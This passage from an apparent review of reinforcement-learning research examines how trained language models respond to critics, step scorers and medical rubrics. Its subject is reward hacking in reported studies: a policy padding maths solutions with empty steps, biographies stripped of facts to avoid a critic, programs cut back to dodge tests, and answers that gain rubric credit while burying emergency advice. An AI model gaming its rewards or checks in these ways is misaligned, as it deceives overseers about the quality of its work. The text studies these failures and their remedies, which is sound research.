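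In practice, a judge sees a single note without the original beside it. The same version of the judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinically critical omissions were only somewhat easier to detect than minor ones. When the note repeated the missing fact in another section, the judge did little better than guessing.

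These judges ran without step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. A judge from Google's Gemini family, whose reasoning can't be switched off, did better. One version flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and no more than 4% of complete ones. But it was also far better at detecting added or altered content. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

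Chen and colleagues found the same imbalance outside medicine. They asked models to correct answer keys, each listing all the acceptable answers to a question. Some keys were right, some contained two wrong entries, and some lacked two correct ones. In one task, the entries were synonyms from a dictionary database. In the other, they were the words from a short list that fit a stated rule, such as containing a double letter.

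| Reviewing model | Task | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Synonyms | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Synonyms | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Synonyms | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | Synonyms | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | Words fitting a rule | 94% | 64% |

If training removed exactly the errors the 14B model catches, the ratio of missing to wrong entries would rise about sixfold under the concentration formula. The gap is much smaller for GPT-5.1, but its rates need to be corrected for false alarms.

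An omission gives a reviewer no statement to challenge. Chen and colleagues show that even a reviewer who judges every candidate entry perfectly can't certify a key as complete without checking every possible entry or knowing how many there should be. This limit applies to people as well as models, though either can still notice a particular omission.

Models may also have a difficulty with omissions that people don't share. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models were much worse at finding deleted passages than inserted ones, even when given the original text. They also cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The physicians' task was too different from the judges' for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that missing content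 isn't always harder to catch.

### Complaints about complete answers

A critic can catch more omissions simply by reporting omissions more often. In the synonym task, Qwen2.5-72B restored more missing entries than the 14B model, but it also added more unsupported entries to keys that were already correct, an average of 5.5 compared with 1.2. Some of these may have been real synonyms that the dictionary lacked.

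GPT-5.1 had the same problem on the word-rule task, where the correct key is certain. It proposed deletions for 64% of the correct keys and additions for 54%. When Chen and colleagues subtracted these false-alarm rates from the detection rates in the table, 30 percentage points remained for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a strict test, because a detection counted only if GPT-5.1 named the particular entry, while any proposed change to a correct key counted as a false alarm.

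These false alarms help explain an apparent conflict with the earlier work on summaries. Saunders and colleagues counted missing content as a flaw, and most of their model's critiques were about it. But every summary leaves something out, so a critic can almost always make this complaint, even when it has missed the important omission. Most of the additional flaws that assisted reviewers reported were minor. The model may also have helped people find important omissions, since some of the hidden flaws were omissions, but the 45% success rate does not separate these from false statements.

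McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off with bugs. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. To control the balance, they generated many critiques and selected one by its reward-model score plus an adjustment for the number of passages it commented on. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best policy.

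The balance matters for training because false complaints also affect the reward. A policy that loses reward whenever a critic claims something is missing would probably learn to add material whether or not the reader needs it. The validity check described in the first section would reduce this pressure only if the checker could distinguish important omissions from trivial ones.

### Listing what should be there

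Critics do better at finding omissions when they first list what the output should contain. Fox and colleagues built a system that extracts the facts from the transcript and then checks the note for each one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told a model to follow the same procedure, and let it reason, flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Changing the wording, the scoring format or the number of votes had not produced a usable detector. The single prompt still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions, and both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

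In the clinical test, the list comes from the transcript, but a reply to a worried parent has no transcript, so its list needs another source, such as a rubric. Chen and colleagues found that models are worse at writing complete lists than at judging individual items. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 when judging whether each word fitted a rule, but 0.67 when listing all the words that did.

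Reasoning raised the listing score to 0.98, so the weakness largely disappears for simple rules. Writing tests for a program is closer to writing a rubric, because no simple rule generates the full set of tests. On that task, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

Reviewing the list may not fill its gaps either. If reviewers mostly remove bad criteria, a rubric could have none left after several rounds of review and still lack the criterion about urgent care.

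### When the outputs can change

Catch rates on fixed notes can't show how a policy's notes would change if it were trained against one of the judges Fox and colleagues tested. Omissions could become more common, because every statement in a note risks a penalty, or less common, if training improved the policy's understanding of consultations.

The catch rates may also change during training, because a policy that adapts to a critic will produce different flaws from those in the test. Even before a policy adapts, planted flaws differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder for people to spot, and more severe on average, than the errors contractors had caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers.

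In the most encouraging trend from the early work, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but that their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. All of those models had learned by imitating human examples. Saunders and colleagues say they don't know whether the trend would continue if both the model that writes the answers and the model that criticizes them were trained with reinforcement learning.

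## Training against critics that look for errors

A policy can satisfy a critic that penalizes false statements by learning to be correct, but also by saying less, hedging, or filling its answers with true but useless statements. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart if they measure something the critic ignores. The critics in the runs below look for false claims, bugs or faulty steps. Policies trained on rubrics tend to write longer answers instead, because a rubric gives points for what an answer includes.

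### Accurate answers to a different question

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that rewarding accuracy alone leads to short answers with little detail, because an answer with one correct fact can be as accurate as an answer with fifty and is much easier to write. They say this happened in their experiments, but their published comparison of rewards shows a different problem.

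The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to write long answers to factual questions. The critic was VeriScore, a system that splits an answer into separate claims and uses a language model to check each claim against web search results. For the reference judgement, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's and chose the answer that better followed the user's request. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

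| What the reward measured | Accuracy of claims | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
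| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, kept the one VeriScore rated most accurate, and trained the model to imitate it. As predicted, accuracy rose, reaching 55.9%, and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. For a related method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, they used only pairs whose two answers were similar in length, because the more accurate answer tended to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to be brief.

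Reinforcement learning on accuracy alone raised the number of supported claims per answer to 30.0, more than in the original model's answers. The reward formula may partly explain this. The reward was $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim earns 0.5, while one with nine earns 0.9 and one with thirty earns 0.97.

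The answers became less relevant instead. In an early experiment, a policy answering a question about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When the reward also counted supported claims, accuracy and detail both improved further, but GPT-4o preferred the policy's answers only 36.9% of the time. The researchers found that these answers contained a larger number of general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

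This is substitution, because the reward did not depend on whether the claims answered the question, even if VeriScore judged the individual claims correctly. Concentration probably occurred too, since unsupported claims fell by more than half while relevance got worse. It is less clear that the answers became worse overall. GPT-4o judged how well they followed the request, and language models are unreliable at spotting false claims in long answers, so it probably gave the answers little credit for having twelve fewer unsupported claims. The study had no human evaluators.

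The corrected reward adds two terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

Here $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$, which puts no weight on detail, GPT-4o preferred the policy's answers 54.4% of the time, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than with the accuracy reward alone. The judge in the reward was the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so even a weak check on the whole answer protected relevance here. But when $\lambda$ was set to 0.1, GPT-4o again preferred the policy's answers less than half the time.

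*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another method for training factual accuracy, also adds a score for general quality. It includes a length penalty, which discourages padded answers rather than overly short ones.

### Eight sentences with fewer facts

A policy can also give less information without writing fewer sentences. In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short biographies in a contest with a critic. The critic picks the sentence that appears to contain the clearest error and states the suspected false claim in a few words. An outside validator checks that the claim appears in that sentence, then checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets the reward; otherwise the policy does. Both models train on the results, so the critic can adapt to the policy's current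 mistakes.

In one example, the untrained critic wrongly denied that the subject of a biography was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected to the more specific claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a mosque, because the prayer had taken place in a church hall.

To test whether training the critic mattered, Wu and colleagues also trained a policy against a frozen copy of the critic. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on eight-sentence biographies.

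| Training | Correct facts | False facts | All facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 31.7 | 61.9% |
| Against a frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 82.5% |
| Against a critic that also trains | 21.6 | 4.8 | 26.4 | 81.7% |

The researchers fixed the number of sentences but not the number of facts. When the policy trained against the frozen critic, its biographies lost about a third of their facts, including nearly two correct ones each. Accuracy doesn't measure this loss, and it was slightly higher with the frozen critic. That difference is probably noise, since RLAC's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three runs. RLAC's number of correct facts had a standard deviation of only 0.3, so its lead of almost four correct facts is probably real, although Wu and colleagues don't report a standard deviation for the frozen critic.

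This contest rewards a policy for stating fewer facts. If the critic always finds a false claim when there is one, the policy wins only when every claim is true. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, a biography with 10 claims wins about 35% of the time, and one with 20 claims wins about 12%. Even without learning more about its subject, a policy can win more often by replacing dates and places with vague praise.

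This incentive exists with a trained critic too, so it doesn't explain why more facts were lost with the frozen critic. Wu and colleagues think the policy quickly learned to evade the frozen critic's fixed patterns. By the end of training, the validator accepted about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic challenged, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. Those figures alone don't show that the policy evaded the critic, because a critic that must always name an error will be wrong more often when fewer errors remain.

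An experiment with computer programs supports their explanation better. In it, the critic proposed a test that a program was likely to fail. Over three rounds of training, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and Wu and colleagues report that the policy avoided detection by simplifying or cutting its programs instead of fixing the bugs. The two critics differed little in their effect on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the policy's success rate rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one.

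The biographies show substitution, because they became more accurate but less informative as they lost correct facts. The programming result is closer to exploitation, because the policy learned to write programs in which the frozen critic could not find errors.

Training a model on accuracy can increase the number of correct facts it states. The policy trained against an adapting critic and a policy trained with an older method that checks every claim in a biography both stated more correct facts than the original model. With Qwen3-8B, a larger model, checking every claim raised the number of correct facts from 22.5 to 25.1, and RLAC raised it to 24.3 with less than a fifth as many checks.

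Neither number measures whether a biography includes the most important events in a person's life. RLAC's critic could not have helped with that, because the validator confirms only false claims that appear in the text, so the critic would get no reward for pointing out a missing event. Training therefore makes the critic better at finding false claims, and under the concentration formula, omissions become a larger share of the flaws that remain.

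### Adding up empty steps

Overall harm is easier to test for in mathematics, because software can check the final answer. Developers sometimes add a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution for correctness. It isn't a critic, but each score applies to a single step, much as a critic's comment applies to a single passage.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added step scores to a reward for correct final answers. Before training, their model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, solved 24.9% of the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. Training on final answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With step scores added, the model solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fewer after later passes.

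The policy had learned to write steps that did no work. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced these, each followed here by its score:

- "Understand pattern" (0.98)
- "Find known numbers" (0.97)
- "Establish formula" (0.96)
- "Plug numbers into formula" (0.94)
- "Solve" (0.93)

These five lines together earned 4.78 points, almost as much as the 5 points for a correct answer. Every score was positive, so each further step raised the total. Eventually the steps were single words and emoji scoring between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total reached 146, about 29 times the reward for solving the problem.

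The scorer's training labels probably contributed. A stronger model tried to finish the solution eight times from each step, and the step was labeled correct if any attempt reached the right answer. "Understand pattern" counts as correct under this rule because it leaves the problem as solvable as before. The scorer therefore learned to recognize steps that don't ruin a solution, whether or not they advance it.

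Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two ways of changing the sum. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and sets anything above zero to zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose points. Their other method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score and ignores the final step. Most of the terms then cancel:

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

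The total equals the first step's score, no matter how many steps follow. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which a policy learned to write only thinking steps without solving the problem. The paper's remedy is to judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step.

To see how these rules differ, suppose that sound and empty steps both score 0.9, a faulty step scores 0.1, a correct answer adds 5 points, and the clipping threshold is 0.9.

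| Solution | Sum of scores | Clipped scores | Differences | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps, right answer | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Three sound steps and a faulty one, wrong answer | 2.8 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Twenty empty steps, no answer | 18.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a plain sum, empty steps score higher than a correct solution. The other rules all rank the correct solution first, but clipping and the lowest-score rule still rank twenty empty steps above an honest attempt with one mistake. Under those two rules, a policy that can't solve a problem would still score higher by writing nothing of substance.

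In the MATH experiment, combining clipping with differences stopped the collapse and brought accuracy to 31.4%, less than a percentage point above training on final answers alone. The step scores added little once padding no longer raised the policy's reward. Penalizing length was not a reliable fix. When Gao, Xu and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense or repeated steps, the padded versions could still receive a higher reward than the originals, even with a fixed penalty per step.

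This is exploitation, and the clearest case in these studies of training making outputs worse overall. Much of the error came from adding up the scores, since a solution can be worthless even when a scorer correctly finds no mistake in any of its hundred steps.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer avoids empty steps but misses invalid reasoning. A policy can reach the right answer by guessing or by skipping a step it could not justify. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the language model Qwen3-32B to look for such flaws. In three models, between 20% and 40% of the solutions with right answers contained invalid reasoning.

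When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. That share had seemed likely to fall as the model became more capable, because such solutions were most common on problems that a model rarely solved.

A steady share can conceal a growing number. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while 30% of right answers rest on flawed reasoning.

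| Out of 100 solutions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 28 | 49 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 12 | 21 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | 30 |

Flaws that the answer check can't detect now account for 21 of the 51 defective solutions, up from 12 of 72. This is concentration, although the number of such flaws also rises. The policy has improved a great deal, but it now reaches the right answer through bad reasoning on some problems it used to get wrong. If training had favoured guessing over sound reasoning, which would be exploitation, the 30% share should have grown.

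To reduce that share, Ding and colleagues trained a small critic to find invalid steps in solutions with right answers. The critic earned 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for an incorrect one. When it correctly called a solution flawed, it lost up to 1 point depending on how far the error it stated was from the recorded one. Without that penalty, a critic could do fairly well by guessing yes or no. Many existing models instead objected to trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

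The policy then earned 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. Because GRPO compares each solution with others for the same problem, the effect of a 0 changes as the policy improves. Suppose that early in training, one of eight attempts is sound, one is flawed and six are wrong. The average reward is −0.63, so training encourages the flawed solution. If five are later sound, one is flawed and two are wrong, the average is 0.38, and training discourages the same solution.

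With this reward, the share of flawed solutions fell during training. Final answers also improved more than under answer-only training at nearly every checkpoint, without needing longer solutions, on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. This critic also looked for faulty steps, but it did not cause the padding that Gao, Xu and colleagues saw, probably because it could only take one point away from a solution and never add any. An extra step therefore brought no benefit and gave the critic another chance to find a fault.

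The improvement in final answers is solid evidence, because a simple rule checks them. The fall in flawed reasoning is harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B located the errors that the critic learned from, so the critic probably misses many of the same errors. Flawed reasoning is also hard to find when the conclusion is correct. Recchia and colleagues' experts identified far fewer errors in arguments that reached the right verdict. Flaws that Qwen3-32B misses may therefore be as common as before.

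### A frozen scorer that held up

Three training runs from 2026 seem to contradict the prediction that a fixed judge eventually fails. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems for more than 300 steps, with a frozen model as the only source of reward, and saw no late collapse.

The critic in Li and colleagues' title is a value model, which reads all or part of a solution and estimates the probability that it will lead to a right answer. "Critic" is the usual name for such a model in reinforcement learning, although it produces a score rather than written criticism. They took theirs from an ordinary training run in which software checked more than half a million solutions, and then froze it.

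Using the value model's raw estimates as the reward made the policy less accurate. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the value model gave lower scores to longer ones. The policy therefore learned to shorten its reasoning, and within 100 steps its solutions were 73% shorter. Accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points in that time and by 32 points by step 230, while the reward rose far above the true success rate. This run used an earlier pair of models and a different length limit. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with their final models, solutions became 35% shorter in 87 steps.

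For the successful runs, they estimated how length affected the score among solutions with the same outcome, subtracted that effect, and turned the corrected score into a pass or fail. Across the three runs, solution length stayed within 13% of its starting value. In a separate test on four sets of problems, a policy from one of these runs averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with the answer checker and 40.0% for the starting policy.

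The pass mark was essential. Li and colleagues also trained policies directly on the length-corrected score, without a pass mark, and varied the strength of the correction. Solutions became shorter with no correction and 34% longer with the strongest. The policy with the strongest correction reached 29.2% on a set of 30 competition problems, above the 25.0% peak of the policy trained with the answer checker, but then fell to 16.2%, below its starting point. By then it was stating its answer 68 times per solution, up from about twice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall with reward models. A pass mark prevents much of this because a solution that has already passed gains nothing from a higher score.

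A frozen scorer can resist exploitation for hundreds of steps if its reward has a ceiling and its developers have corrected its main bias. The failed runs are clear cases of exploitation, and they show that the scorer's bias determines whether solutions become shorter or longer. That bias can explain the 73% fall without any general tendency toward brevity.

However, the successful runs were a fairly easy test. The starting policy had already been trained for 700 steps, and even training with the answer checker improved it by less than two points, so the policies had limited room to change. The scorer also became less strict. At the start, it passed about one percentage point more solutions than were correct, and by step 300 the excess was about five points. When the answer checker supplied the reward for a random half of the solutions, the excess ended at 1.3 points. All of these comparisons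 use final answers, so they would not reveal an increase in correct answers reached by invalid reasoning, a flaw that Ding and colleagues found in about 30% of solutions with correct answers.

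## Training against rubrics

A rubric mostly rewards what an answer includes, so a model can satisfy it while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. The two most informative studies of this effect, both from 2026, focus on medical questions.

### Credit for things the answer didn't say

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. They did two runs per subject, changing only the verifier, the model that decides which criteria an answer meets. They compared each verifier's decisions with those of a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They did not use the panel's judgements in the reward. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B,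 agreed with it on 92% of both.

The panel and the verifier graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores comes from how they applied the criteria and not from what the rubrics left out. To follow this gap, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

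$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all the criteria for 300 test prompts. $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit. If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

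A rising rate doesn't prove that answers got worse, because it would also rise if false credits arrived at a steady pace while real improvements ran out. The panel's scores show a large improvement followed by a small decline. In medicine, the panel's average score for the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, a public test made of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the same policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong verifier finished at 31.6%.

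Other groups have seen the same divergence. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper fall on science questions, where a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy dropped 22 points from its peak while the training judge's score kept rising. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The policy learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight settings.

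When the strong verifier and the panel disagree, the panel may be the one that is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, and the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. The researchers also trained only one policy per configuration, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

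### The same mistakes throughout training

If a policy learns where its verifier is weakest, the verifier's mistakes should become more concentrated there. To examine this, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the verifier wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some. In 35%, the verifier credited a claim that was not in the answer, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

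Training produced more wrong credits but barely changed these proportions, which is evidence against the idea that a policy gradually moves toward whatever its critic is worst at detecting. The proportions were also nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

This evidence would not show a shift from missing facts to missing warnings, because the language model that described each mistake was told to give its logical form and leave out the subject matter. The count also covers only criteria that were in the rubric. Within those limits, the evidence fits Fox and colleagues' finding that judges often overlook missing content, since about 70% of the wrongly awarded credits went to answers that lacked something the criterion required.

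### More complete and less accurate

A perfect verifier would still apply an imperfect rubric. To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of judges compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they couldn't.

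The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the average change in these ratings from the untrained model to the trained policy.

| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
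| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The instructions to these judges probably enlarged the reversal. The judges were told to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that rubric training tends to produce. On HealthBench, where answers lengthened less, the judges without a rubric were more evenly split, preferring the untrained model on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner.

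Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics rewarded. They found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

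The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false showed no such pattern. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and nobody has yet retrained this policy on a rubric with a different balance to see whether the false claims disappear.

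Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the untrained model still beat all four trained policies when the judge didn't see the rubric.

### The referral that comes too late

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal but explains it differently. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 300 steps on medical rubrics of up to 60 criteria, using a weighted sum like the one Gunjal and colleagues used. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, which physicians agreed on, for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular user.

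Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These figures are averages over three training runs. Appropriateness fell in all three, and in every run with an 8-billion-parameter model. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures, so the difference between them comes from the criteria.

The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained model. Its answers often still included the key advice, but far down. In one reply about an emergency, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

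In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. The repeat runs, which saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, showed no initial rise in appropriateness like the one Gao and colleagues measured with reward models.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts on the physicians' criteria matched individual physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians matched one another, scoring 0.62 against their 0.65 on a measure of agreement. It did worst on the criteria about complex answers, with 0.45 against 0.57. Under a judge from the training judge's family, appropriateness fell much less, by 8 points, and coverage rose much more, by 18 points. The share of physician criteria that this judge passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed also grew, from 28% before training to about 45% after it. So the policy probably also learned to exploit the training judge's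 particular leniencies.

### What a sum pays for

A weighted sum pays a fixed price for each criterion. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising any $p_i$ by ten percentage points adds a tenth of that criterion's share of the weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. A small model may lack the clinical reasoning to decide correctly whether a patient needs emergency care, but it needs almost none to remind the patient to drink fluids. If the two criteria have equal weights, the model will learn to give the reminder first, and the easy points will add up as they did in the invented fever rubric.

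This explains why a policy might neglect the decision, but not why its decisions would get worse than the untrained model's. For that to happen, earning the easy points must also make the decision worse. The harm probably comes from length, because every added tip pushes the urgent advice further down or distracts from it. The tips that meet the easy criteria then compete with the decision for the reader's attention, just as the two qualities compete for effort in the ten-unit example.

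The proposed remedy, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and pays for a group only if the answer meets everything in it. With $W_k$ as the total weight of group $k$, and treating the criteria as independent, the expected reward becomes

$$E[R] = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} p_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose a group has four criteria of equal weight, and the policy meets three easy ones 90% of the time each and the decisive one 5% of the time. A small improvement on the decisive criterion raises the reward 18 times as much as the same improvement on an easy one, whereas under the plain sum both would raise it equally.

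ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a condition that makes an answer fail the group whatever else it contains. One training prompt came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria into four groups: emergency recognition (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the emergency group if it doesn't recommend urgent evaluation. But ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so an answer that fails only the emergency group earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

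To check these incentives without training anything, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The middle column shows a version that groups the original criteria word for word and adds no failure clauses.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
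| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a policy could delete the most important advice, name one more item, and gain more than six points overall. Deleting the advice changed the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase did.

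However, grouping hardly changed how much the score fell when the key advice was deleted. Many of the untrained answers probably failed the relevant group already, so they had no credit to lose. If so, grouping helps at first mainly by giving less credit for empty mentions. ProRubric also penalizes needless tests. Neither gives much credit for the decisive advice until the rest of its group is nearly complete.

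### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers then retrained the 4-billion-parameter model with one change at a time. Each trained result is an average of three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
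| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, with a KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Sum, with one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Criteria grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, with one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
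| ProRubric, with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that length didn't cause the drop in appropriateness. That conclusion is too strong, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the only runs in the table that came close to the original appropriateness had answers averaging fewer than 5,000 characters. But length can't be the whole cause, since grouping the criteria raised appropriateness by about nine points while answers stayed above 10,000 characters.

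A strong KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, restored most of the appropriateness but also removed about two thirds of the gain in coverage. A weaker penalty combined with ProRubric worked better. The policy trained with both kept most of the untrained model's appropriateness and still gained about four points of coverage.

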